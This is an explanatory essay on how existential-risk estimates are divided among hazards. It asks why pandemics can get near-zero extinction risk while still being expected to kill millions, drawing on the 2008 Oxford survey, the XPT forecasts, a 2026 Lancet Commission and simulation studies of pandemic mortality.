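# Giving pandemics zero existential risk while counting their deaths: how estimates of catastrophe are divided by hazard

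## What does it mean to give a hazard zero existential risk?

Researchers who estimate the chance of a disaster affecting all of humanity usually split the estimate by cause, such as nuclear war, pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and asteroids. Each of these is a hazard category, a class of causes to which the analyst assigns a share of the total risk. Some analysts divide pandemics further into those caused by natural pathogens (disease agents that arose without deliberate genetic modification) and those caused by engineered pathogens (agents that people deliberately modified or built).

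Some people who estimate existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future, attribute none or almost none of it to pandemics. The same people may expect pandemics to kill millions and perhaps billions. These views are consistent because a death toll and existential risk measure different things. But analysts use "zero" loosely. They arrive at it in at least four ways, some of which have little to do with how dangerous pandemics are.

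### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, but authors differ on how large. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the early academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review of the book by Baum (2009). The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) estimated global risks in 2022, set it much higher. An event had to kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* With about 8 billion people alive, that means 800 million deaths, eighty times the older threshold. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would therefore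 be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but not by the XPT's.

Extinction is the end of the human species, though in the XPT a fall in world population to fewer than 5,000 people also counted. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry is about premature extinction.

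An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction also destroys that potential.

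Existential risk covers more than extinction because, according to Greaves, people who study these risks worry at least as much about some outcomes that leave survivors. Greaves's examples include a pandemic that massively cuts the population and reduces the survivors to subsistence, after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Ord similarly divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord deliberately excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity comes out of them. On this definition, a pandemic that killed half the world and set civilisation back five centuries would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually recovered.

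Definitions of existential catastrophe also differ in how certain the loss has to be, so one belief can produce two different figures. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that its arrival should still count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average value of humanity's possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Under this definition, an event is existential if it removes a large fraction of that value, where "large" might mean 90% or 50%. A pandemic that kills a third of humanity and leaves a 2% chance that civilisation never recovers removes something like 2% of the expected value, so it would not be an existential catastrophe. An analyst who classifies events by how they finally turn out would give the same pandemic a 2% chance of being one. Classifying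 by final outcome is safer for dividing risk among hazards, because it includes small chances of ruin.

Comparisons with AI often use the term p(doom), which means a person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, usually from AI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. PauseAI's own examples of doom include a biological weapon created by an AI killing a large portion of the population, which need not be existential in Ord's sense.

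### From deaths to existential risk

A hazard's existential component is the probability of existential catastrophe that an estimate assigns to it. To see how it can part company with the death toll, take one hazard over one period, say pandemics over the next century, and sort the possible worst events by severity. Each severity needs two probabilities: the chance that an event of that size happens, and the chance that an event of that size, once it has happened, proves existential. Multiply the two, do the same for every severity, and add up the results:

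X = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here X is the existential component, each p is the probability of an event at one severity, and each q is the probability that such an event is existential. Expected deaths, D, come from the same list of events:

D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where each d is the number of people killed. The p's are identical in the two sums and only the weights differ. The weight d rises in step with the toll, so an event that kills 2 billion people counts for twice as much as one that kills 1 billion. The weight q can stay at or near zero over most of the range and climb only at the very top. If q is zero at every severity that the hazard can reach, X is zero whatever happens to D.

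Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst believes the following about pandemics over a century.

| Deaths in the worst pandemic | Probability | Chance that it is existential | Added to expected deaths | Added to existential component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| 100 million | 10% | 0 | 10 million | 0 |
| 2 billion | 2% | 0 | 40 million | 0 |
| Total | | | 55 million | 0 |

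Suppose also that a second hazard has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and is otherwise harmless. Its existential risk is 0.1% and its expected deaths are 8 million. The analyst would attribute all of the existential risk to this hazard, but nearly seven times as many expected deaths to pandemics. The 55 million expected deaths from pandemics are all non-existential harm, meaning deaths, illness and other losses from events that do not end or permanently ruin humanity's future.

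If we change one cell, so that a pandemic that kills 2 billion people has a 5% chance of proving existential, the existential component of pandemics rises from zero to 0.1% (2% times 5%), the same as the other hazard's. The expected deaths among people alive at the time do not change. Two analysts can therefore agree on how often pandemics will occur and how many people they will kill, but disagree about whether pandemics are an existential risk. Their disagreement comes entirely from q, the quantity for which we have the least historical evidence.

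Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), published a version of this decomposition for extinction alone. They picture three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

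p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. In the terms used above, c × g is the probability of a global catastrophe and e is the chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction. The resilience layer rests on simple facts about where people are. They live scattered over the planet, some go for months without outside contact, and some have several years of stored food. An analyst who thinks this layer very strong against disease will have a tiny e, and hence a tiny p, even with a high c and a high g.

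Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halving any one of the three factors halves the probability of extinction. Halving c also halves expected deaths, because it removes half the catastrophes of every size, but halving an already small e hardly changes them.

### Four things a zero can mean

A zero in a table of risks may be meant literally, as a claim that no event in the category, however severe, could end or permanently ruin humanity's future within the period. This is a much stronger claim than "very unlikely", and it is hard to defend for a category as broad as pandemics, which includes pathogens that nobody has yet built.

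Far more often, the analyst means a small number and rounds it down to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that most harmful events with some unprecedented feature pose "essentially zero risk" of extinction, where "essentially" leaves room for a small risk. Other analysts apply a screening threshold, a probability below which they ignore a risk or report it as zero. Both practices are reasonable, but rounding can hide many expected deaths. In a table of whole percentages, a 0.4% chance of extinction appears as 0%. With 8 billion people alive, 0.4% corresponds to 32 million expected deaths, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

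A hazard can also get a zero because the model leaves out certain outcomes or years. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly exclude existential risks other than extinction. A reader who took their p for the whole existential component would be treating unrecoverable collapse as impossible, which they never claim. Similarly, a plague that left a million survivors who never rebuilt anything would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition but would not meet the XPT's threshold for extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the XPT's and that his estimates run to 2120, while the XPT's stop at 2100. An analyst who looks ahead only to 2030 will record no risk from a pathogen that nobody can make before 2040.

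Finally, an analyst who gives pandemics zero existential risk may have counted that risk under another hazard. If an AI system designs and releases a pathogen, the deaths come from disease, but PauseAI's list would put the event under p(doom). An analyst who does the same and then enters zero for pandemics has moved the risk without changing the total. This can also happen with sequences of disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers, followed by a catastrophe that kills the survivors but that an advanced civilisation would easily have avoided. They classify the whole sequence by the war that began it, so if the later catastrophe were a plague, it would not count towards the pandemic risk.

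It can be hard to tell which of these applies. In the XPT, the biorisk experts' median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for non-state actors. Yet the same small group's median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 1%. The different dates may explain some of the gap, and a median of zero requires only that half the group answered zero. Williams offers two further explanations. The forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular pathways. Or the experts may have had in mind pathways that the questions did not cover, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, if they assumed that an AI would not count as a non-state actor.

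### The 2008 survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an early set of estimates covering both deaths and extinction. The organisers of a conference on global catastrophic risk, held in Oxford in July 2008, informally surveyed the participants. For each of eight hazards, participants gave their best guess of the chance, before 2100, of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. The table below shows the median estimates for four of the hazards, along with the ratios between adjacent columns, calculated from those medians.

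| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Million-to-billion ratio | Billion-to-extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 12 | 100 |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 3 | 5 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3 | 10 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 2 | 1 |

Of the four hazards, natural pandemics have the highest probability of killing a million people and by far the lowest of causing extinction. The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, half as likely to kill a billion, and one fortieth as likely to kill everyone. The last column is a rough stand-in for q. If we read the medians as one person's beliefs, a natural pandemic that had killed a billion people would have a 1% chance of causing extinction.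 The chance would be 20% for an engineered pandemic and 100% for superintelligent AI. The participants gave AI and natural pandemics the same 5% chance of killing a billion people, but thought AI was a hundred times more likely to cause extinction.

The survey's 0.05% extinction risk for natural pandemics rounds to zero in whole percentages. Their expected deaths are still large, since a 5% chance of at least a billion deaths contributes at least 50 million on its own. The rounded zero applies only to natural pandemics. The survey gives engineered pandemics a 2% extinction risk, forty times higher, so citing it for the claim that "pandemics" carry no extinction risk would leave out the larger estimate.

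These are weak data, and Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take them "with a grain of salt". They name several biases that may have affected the answers, including unpacking bias (giving a category a higher total probability once it has been split into parts) and the availability heuristic (judging events more likely when examples come easily to mind). The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk. The ratios need even more caution than the medians, since the median answers in two columns may come from different participants.

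The estimates also depend on how the rows and columns are defined. Participants considered only the single biggest pandemic of each type, but all nuclear wars together. A separate row for all wars overlaps with the nuclear one. If an army released a plague, the deaths could count under war or under engineered pandemics. The most severe column covers only extinction, so it excludes a collapse without recovery.

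Sandberg and Bostrom also left blank answers out of the medians, though they conceded that some blanks might have meant a probability of zero. If enough people skipped the question about extinction from natural pandemics because they thought such an extinction was impossible, the true median was below 0.05% and may have been zero.

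## Who puts the existential risk of pandemics at or near zero, and what harm do they still count?

A prominent recent example is the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its assessment of the worst threats to human health between 2025 and 2100 at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The commission's chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health statistics centre at the University of Washington. According to Cazeneuve (2026), in *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar*, its members include 35 specialists in fields such as health, economics and security.

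The Commission named 17 threats and singled out two for their "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, which includes the use of AI to create new bioweapons. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the other 15 include naturally occurring pandemics, obesity, smoking and air pollution.

### How the Lancet Commission sorted its threats

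The Commission started from hundreds of possible threats and used a new IHME risk analysis of 204 countries and territories, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). It sought the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. This definition of a threat is deliberately broad, which is why the list includes both low educational attainment and nuclear war.

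The Commission used disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) to compare such different threats. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. For each threat, the members modelled plausible best and worst scenarios for 2025 to 2100. They call the difference between them "amenable" DALYs, the health loss that policy could still prevent.

The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the Commission's pyramid of threats. At the top are threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. In the middle are major catastrophic threats, each of which the Commission expects to cause more than 1 billion DALYs by 2100. At the bottom is the wider range of risks and causes that shape health over the century.

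The top level therefore includes threats that might end the species, a criterion close to the existential component X in the formula given earlier. The middle level includes threats because of their total health burden, which behaves much like expected deaths, D. Natural pandemics qualified only on health burden.

Accounts differ on what the billion refers to. Dockrill writes that each of the 15 threats is associated with more than 1 billion potentially avoidable DALYs. But *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Kanem said at the launch that the billion is the total forecast "in the reference scenario", the Commission's baseline. The two figures could differ widely, since a disease might cause 2 billion DALYs of which policy could prevent only half a billion. Kanem's version is more likely to be right, because she co-chaired the work and both Cazeneuve's account and the summit's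 own description match hers. If so, the Commission expects natural pandemics to cause the loss of more than 1 billion years of healthy life by 2100, and their place in the middle level does not depend on how much of that loss policy could prevent.

Kanem put the burden of COVID-19 at roughly 500 million DALYs, so the threshold of 1 billion is equivalent to two COVID-19 pandemics in 75 years. Dockrill gives the Commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury over that period as 246 billion DALYs, so the threshold is about 0.4% of the total.

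The extinction threats do not have the largest amenable burdens. The Commission estimates that action against obesity could avert 23.1 billion DALYs by 2100. Europa Press gives 16.1 billion for better education and 13.8 billion for income inequality, but about 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The last figure includes about 133 million deaths. The AI and nuclear figures are this low because the Commission took account of probability as well as impact, and both events are unlikely. DALYs also leave out people who are never born, so on this measure an extinction costs only what it does to the people who live through it or die in it. (The Commission worked out each burden separately and the burdens overlap, so they cannot be added together.)

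The Commission put AI and nuclear war at the top of the pyramid because it gave the possibility of extinction some importance beyond the DALYs. The DALYs alone would give no reason to rank them there.

### Did the Commission give pandemics a zero?

The Commission did not apply the extinction label to natural pandemics, but there is good reason to think it did not mean that their chance of causing extinction is zero. Cazeneuve reports that the document neither ranks the threats nor compares their probabilities.

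The Commission's treatment of other hazards also suggests that a missing label does not necessarily mean zero existential risk. It accepted that asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes "can, in theory, cause human extinction", as Anderson quotes it, but left them off the list because they are so unlikely before 2100. This amounts to a screening threshold, but the Commission does not appear to have published a number for it or said whether natural pandemics fell below it.

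The Commission left out mirror life for a different reason. Mirror bacteria, which are still hypothetical, would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and might evade many immune defences. Dockrill reports that the Commission acknowledged their hypothesised potential to cause extinction but excluded them because nobody has made them yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. CSIS's podcast summary *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* likewise calls mirror life "too early to include". The omission reflects ignorance, so it would be a mistake to read it as a low estimate.

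The Commission places "naturally occurring" pandemics in its middle level. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, it would count the deaths under malicious AI. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) lists AI-designed plague organisms among the routes to disaster in that category, along with the collapse of government systems and the loss of control over AI itself. A pathogen that people engineered without AI has no obvious place among the 17 threats. The Commission therefore provides evidence only about natural pandemics, which are probably the part of the pandemic category least likely to cause extinction.

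The Commission also took its extinction estimates from others. There is no historical record of human extinction to model, so it relied on experts and superforecasters, citing the superforecasters' record of accuracy. Anderson traces the figures to the 2022 XPT, in which superforecasters gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and AI specialists gave it 3%. The forecasts were four years old when the Commission published them, and opinion about AI has changed since they were made. Anderson mentions that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. The XPT also covered pathogens, so we can check the Commission's classification against its forecasts.

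### What the XPT forecasters said about pathogens

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they could exchange arguments and revise their forecasts. The organisers hoped to learn what well-informed people would believe about rare disasters after hearing the best case for other views.

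The answers to the pathogen questions are harder to interpret for two reasons. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens in a separate survey, so the catastrophe and extinction figures may come from partly different sets of people. There were also few biorisk experts, only seven by the end, so one or two of them changing their minds could move the median a long way.

The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left. The last column divides the extinction median by the catastrophe median. As in the 2008 table, this ratio is a rough estimate of q, here the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction.

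| Pathogens | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |
| Natural | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Three of the four extinction medians round to zero, even to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. None of the catastrophe medians is negligible. The superforecasters gave natural and engineered pathogens each about a 1% chance of causing an event that kills at least 800 million people. A 1% chance of such an event amounts to at least 8 million expected deaths.

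The superforecasters and the experts nearly agree about natural pathogens. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe slightly more likely than the experts did. They thought extinction about a fifth as likely, but even the experts put its probability at only 1 in 10,000.

The groups disagree much more about engineered pathogens. The experts' estimate for extinction is a hundred times the superforecasters'. The experts thought a catastrophe was 3.75 times as likely, and that such a catastrophe was about 27 times as likely to go on to kill nearly everyone (3.75 × 27 is roughly 100). Most of the disagreement is therefore about this second probability, q. The participants in the 2008 Oxford survey, whose medians implied a q of 20%, were nearer to the experts.

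These ratios need the same caution as the ones from 2008, and the separate survey is another reason for caution. But only a large distortion could produce a factor of 27.

Superforecasters and biorisk experts both put the risk of extinction from natural pathogens at 0.01% or below, at least forty times less than the 0.4% that the superforecasters gave AI. The Lancet Commission's decision not to label natural pandemics existential therefore fits the forecasts well. Engineered pandemics do not belong at the top of the pyramid either if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% is right, but they do if the biorisk experts' 1% is, since that is more than double the superforecasters' figure for AI. The Commission quoted specialists as well as superforecasters on AI. If it had given specialists on biology the same weight, it would have had a reasonable case for listing engineered pandemics separately,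 whether or not AI helped make the pathogen.

### Can forecasting records settle the disagreement?

The superforecasters have a record of accuracy and the experts were few, which are reasons to favor the superforecasters. The experts may also have gone into biosecurity because they already thought the risk was high. But they may know about specific dangers that a generalist would miss, and they might be reluctant to describe those dangers to a team of strangers. We do not see a way to weigh these considerations precisely.

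By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes. It found no link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore gave no reason to trust low estimates of extinction risk more than high ones, or the reverse.

This result weakens the Commission's stated reason for relying on superforecasters, at least for extinction. It does not show their estimates are wrong. Thirty-eight questions is a modest sample, and skill at predicting events two or three years ahead may have little to do with skill at judging a once-in-history event.

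Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide almost no evidence about which group was right about engineered pathogens. The probability of that survival is 99.99% under the superforecasters' estimate and 99% under the experts'. If an observer in 2022 gave each estimate a 50% chance of being right, survival to 2100 should raise the superforecasters' share only to about 50.2%. Better evidence will have to come from other sources, such as smaller outbreaks, what laboratories become able to make, and how well isolated groups could hold out.

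The medians also hide how individuals answered. Some forecasters entered exactly zero, which is a stronger claim than any of the figures above.

### Other estimates of the worst outcome

*12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015, contains some of the lowest figures. They estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" within 100 years, in which humanity dies out or civilisation collapses and never recovers. They put it at 0.0001%, or one in a million, for a global pandemic and 0.01% for synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones.

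Pamlin and Armstrong's outcome is broader than the XPT's because it includes a collapse that leaves survivors, so anyone answering both questions would have to give it at least as high a probability. Yet their number for natural pandemics is 18 times lower than the superforecasters'. The definitions cannot explain this difference, so it must come from different judgements about the world. Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 5% chance to a natural pandemic severe enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact, so in their view only about one such pandemic in 50,000 would lead to that impact. They gave a 1% chance to the equivalent event from synthetic biology.

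Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has also asked about both levels of severity. Its questions on global catastrophe use the same 10% fall in population as the XPT, but its worst outcome, which it calls near-extinction, is a fall of at least 95%. With 8 billion people alive, that could leave 400 million survivors, 80,000 times as many as the XPT's definition of extinction allows. A Metaculus forecast of near-extinction should therefore be higher than an XPT forecast of extinction even if the forecasters hold identical views, so we would not put the two in the same column.

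Other authors put the existential risk from engineered pathogens much higher. Ord estimates it at 1 in 30 over the next century, and the biosecurity specialist Andrew Snyder-Beattie gives 1–3%.

### A model of ordinary pandemic deaths

These estimates provide little information about pandemics that kill 5 million or 50 million people, which are far more likely than the ones in the XPT's questions. The most useful source on these smaller pandemics is a simulation study, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. The historical record of severe pandemics is short, so Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) generated a large catalogue of artificial ones, using a method that analysts also use for floods and earthquakes.

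Each simulated event begins with a "spark", the place where a pathogen first spreads among people. The model then simulates the disease's spread through the world's population along realistic travel patterns, accounting for each country's preparedness, vaccination campaigns and other measures against the disease. From all the simulated events, the researchers calculated the average number of deaths per year and the chance that deaths in a year would exceed any given number.

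They estimated that respiratory pandemics, mainly influenza and new coronaviruses, will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. They expected viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola to kill about 26,000 a year, 72% of them in Africa. They also concluded that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of occurring in any given year, so it should not be considered a once-in-a-century event.

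*Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* (Joi, 2024) reports that a different Lancet commission, on investing in health, put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 23% within ten years and 48% within 25. Both figures correspond to about 2.6% a year, which is within Madhav and colleagues' range. Madhav and colleagues wrote their study partly as a background paper for that commission, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. If the annual rate stayed the same for 75 years, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 86%.

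Few years come near the average of 2.5 million deaths. Madhav and colleagues stress that deaths vary enormously from year to year, and a simple calculation suggests that most of the expected deaths come from rare pandemics worse than COVID-19. Joi describes a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 as one that kills more than 25 million people. If every pandemic of that size or larger killed exactly 25 million, a 2.6% chance each year would mean an average of 650,000 deaths annually, about a quarter of the estimate. For smaller pandemics to account for the rest, ones half as deadly as COVID-19 would have to strike about every seven years, far more often than they did in the past century.

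That makes the average sensitive to assumptions about events nobody has observed recently. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty about this end of the distribution, and their estimate is much larger than one Fan, Jamison and Summers published in 2017. Outsiders cannot fully check the model, since most of the researchers worked for a biotechnology company, Ginkgo Bioworks, and some of the data and code are proprietary. But the researchers think 2.5 million is probably too low, because they modelled only some of the pathogens that could cause pandemics.

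### The estimates side by side

If a cell in the last column of the table below has two percentages, the first is for natural pathogens and the second is for engineered ones.

| Estimate | Worst outcome considered | Period | Natural | Engineered | Other harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.05% | 2% | At least 1 billion deaths: 5%, 10% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | 100 years | 0.0001% | 0.01% | Event that could lead to the worst outcome: 5%, 1% |
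| XPT superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | At least 10% of humanity dead: 1%, 0.8% |
| XPT biorisk experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | At least 10% of humanity dead: 0.85%, 3% |
| Lancet Commission | "Extinction potential" | 2025–2100 | Label withheld | Under malicious AI if made with AI | More than 1 billion DALYs from natural pandemics |
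| Madhav and colleagues | None | Yearly average | No estimate | No estimate | 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics |

The four numerical estimates for natural pandemics differ by a factor of 500, from one in a million to one in 2,000. Rounded to whole percentages, they would all be zero, and readers would think that the sources agreed. For most purposes they do agree, since even the highest is small compared with the same people's estimates for engineered pathogens. The estimates for engineered pathogens range from 0.01% to 2%, so whether they round to zero depends on the source.

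Madhav and colleagues' figure of 2.5 million deaths a year is an expected toll, so it neither supports nor contradicts a zero in the extinction columns. We can use it to estimate how much harm remains if the zero is right. Over the 75 years that the Lancet Commission considered, it comes to about 188 million deaths. If COVID-19 caused 500 million DALYs and killed about 25 million people, each death corresponds to 20 DALYs, so 188 million deaths correspond very roughly to 3.8 billion DALYs. This is nearly four times the Commission's threshold for a major catastrophic threat. The total would be higher if future pandemics killed more young people than COVID-19 did.

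The 188 million deaths also exceed the 133 million that the Commission thinks action against nuclear conflict could avert by 2100. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers come from different models, and the first is a total while the second counts only avoidable deaths. Still, expected deaths from natural pandemics seem to be in the same range as those from nuclear conflict, even though only nuclear conflict is labeled an extinction risk.

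Extinction accounts for very little of this toll of 188 million. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural pathogens at 0.0018%, which for 8 billion people is 144,000 expected deaths. Replacing that chance with zero would lower the toll by less than 0.1%. The biorisk experts' estimate of 0.01% gives 800,000 expected deaths, about 0.4% of the toll.

Even the XPT's catastrophes account for only a modest share of expected pandemic deaths. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths adds 8 million to the expected toll. If the typical catastrophe killed half of humanity, it would add 40 million, about a fifth of the total. Unless giant pandemics have much more weight in the simulations than the forecasters gave them, most expected deaths come from pandemics that kill fewer than one person in ten.

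## Why might a pandemic kill billions and still not end humanity?

A disease that killed 90% of the people alive today would leave about 800 million survivors, roughly the world's population in 1750. The case for giving pandemics little or no existential risk rests on the difference between killing most people and killing everyone. Its supporters can accept that a pandemic might kill billions and still claim that q, the chance that such a pandemic is existential, is close to zero. Most of them are thinking of extinction, and whether the survivors would rebuild is a separate question.

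The number of survivors depends on how many people the disease infects and how many of those die:

S = N(1 − af)

N is the world population, a is the share that the disease infects, and f is the share of infected people who die. The results below assume a population of 8 billion.

| Share infected | Share of infected who die | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 2.4 billion | 5.6 billion |
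| 90% | 90% | 6.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 99% | 99% | 7.8 billion | 159 million |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | almost 8 billion | 1.6 million |

In *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that disputes Ord's estimates, Fodor takes about 7,000 people as the smallest population from which humanity could recover. For infection alone to leave fewer survivors than that, the share of people infected and the share of infected people who die would both have to exceed 99.9999%.

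Famine and war could kill more people after a pandemic, but Fodor doubts that they would cause extinction. A disease that deadly would also cripple armies, and the more people it killed, the more stored food there would be for each survivor. This argument may be too optimistic about food, which would still have to reach the survivors. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, warns that a pandemic could remove so many workers that supply chains fail. Even then, hunger would have to kill almost everyone the disease had spared to end humanity.

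Survivors also have to find one another, so the total number of them can mislead. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, cite ecological studies that put the minimum for a single population at about 50 people in the short term and 500 in the long term. In the last row of the table, one person in 5,000 survives, which would still leave 2,000 people in a city of 10 million.

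Even forecasters who take engineered pathogens seriously expect most engineered pandemics to leave survivors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the XPT forecasts to calculate the chance that an engineered pandemic, once it happens, leads to extinction: 0.2% for the superforecasters and 3.9% for the experts. These figures are lower than the 1.3% and 33% given earlier because they cover smaller pandemics as well as those that kill a tenth of humanity.

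### Reaching every isolated group

During the 1918 influenza pandemic, New Caledonia and American Samoa imposed effective quarantines and had no deaths from the disease, according to Turchin and Green. The world has around a million islands, and some islanders avoid outsiders altogether. Turchin and Green think the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who are hostile to visitors, might well carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared.

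They also propose preparing some islands as refuges. A good refuge would be several thousand kilometres from any large settlement and away from the main shipping routes. It would have 100 to 1,000 residents and its own food, water and energy. It would need a harbour but preferably no airstrip, since aircraft spread disease quickly. Only a few islands meet all these criteria. A bunker or a nuclear submarine could add protection.

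Simple arithmetic explains why isolation looks like such a strong defence. If n groups each have an independent chance s of escaping the disease, the chance that none of them escapes is

(1 − s)ⁿ

With 100 groups that each have only a 5% chance, this is about 0.6%. With 1,000 groups it is effectively zero.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Turchin and Green point out that migratory birds carry influenza to remote islands, and that ships carrying infected people might wander the oceans for months. A single property of a pathogen could therefore get it past many quarantines. If there were a 1% chance of a pathogen getting past all of them this way, the chance of losing every group would be at least 1%, however many groups there were. Mirror bacteria are one reason to take this possibility seriously, because they might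 not need human hosts to spread.

The example of 1918 is also limited because the islands had warning. A pathogen that spread around the world before anyone noticed it could arrive before a quarantine began. This would matter less for people who almost never have visitors, but there are few such people.

Earlier analysts cited by Turchin and Green concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to make a difference. Refuges seem more likely to help in a pandemic, because an infection that spreads only between people leaves land and crops usable. Turchin and Green make an exception for several lethal diseases that circulate together for a long time.

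### Killing nearly everyone it infects

The Zaire species of Ebola virus kills around 90% of the people it infects, and Fodor knows of no deadlier infection that passes readily between living people. It's unclear whether the rate would be as high in places with better medical care. Even at that rate, if the virus infected everyone on Earth, about 800 million people would survive.

People also differ in age, genes and past infections. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults but spared the elderly in many places, probably because a similar virus had infected them in childhood. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to overcome all of these differences. If one person in 100,000 were resistant, 80,000 people would survive.

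However, natural diseases are a poor guide to what is biologically possible. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce, and killing every host does not help them do that. That no disease this lethal has evolved is therefore weak evidence that nobody could make one.

Fodor replies that biology imposes trade-offs, so changing one property of a pathogen tends to affect others. Ord had discussed a 2012 experiment in which Ron Fouchier's team produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and had mentioned that H5N1 kills about 60% of the people it infects. Fodor points out that none of the six ferrets that caught the new strain through the air died of it, and that the strain spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic influenza.

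This is a fair correction, but evidence from six ferrets cannot establish a general rule. Fodor also argues that biologists understand too little about topics like protein folding and immune evasion to design a pathogen to order. This suggests the task is hard now, but it is little guide to what biologists will know in 2080. Some of the gaps have already narrowed, particularly in predicting protein structure.

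### Spreading while its hosts die or hide

Most epidemics end before they have infected everyone. Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest standard model, where everyone mixes evenly, the share of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

a = 1 − e^(−R₀a)

If R₀ is 3, a is about 94%, so nearly 480 million people out of 8 billion never catch it.

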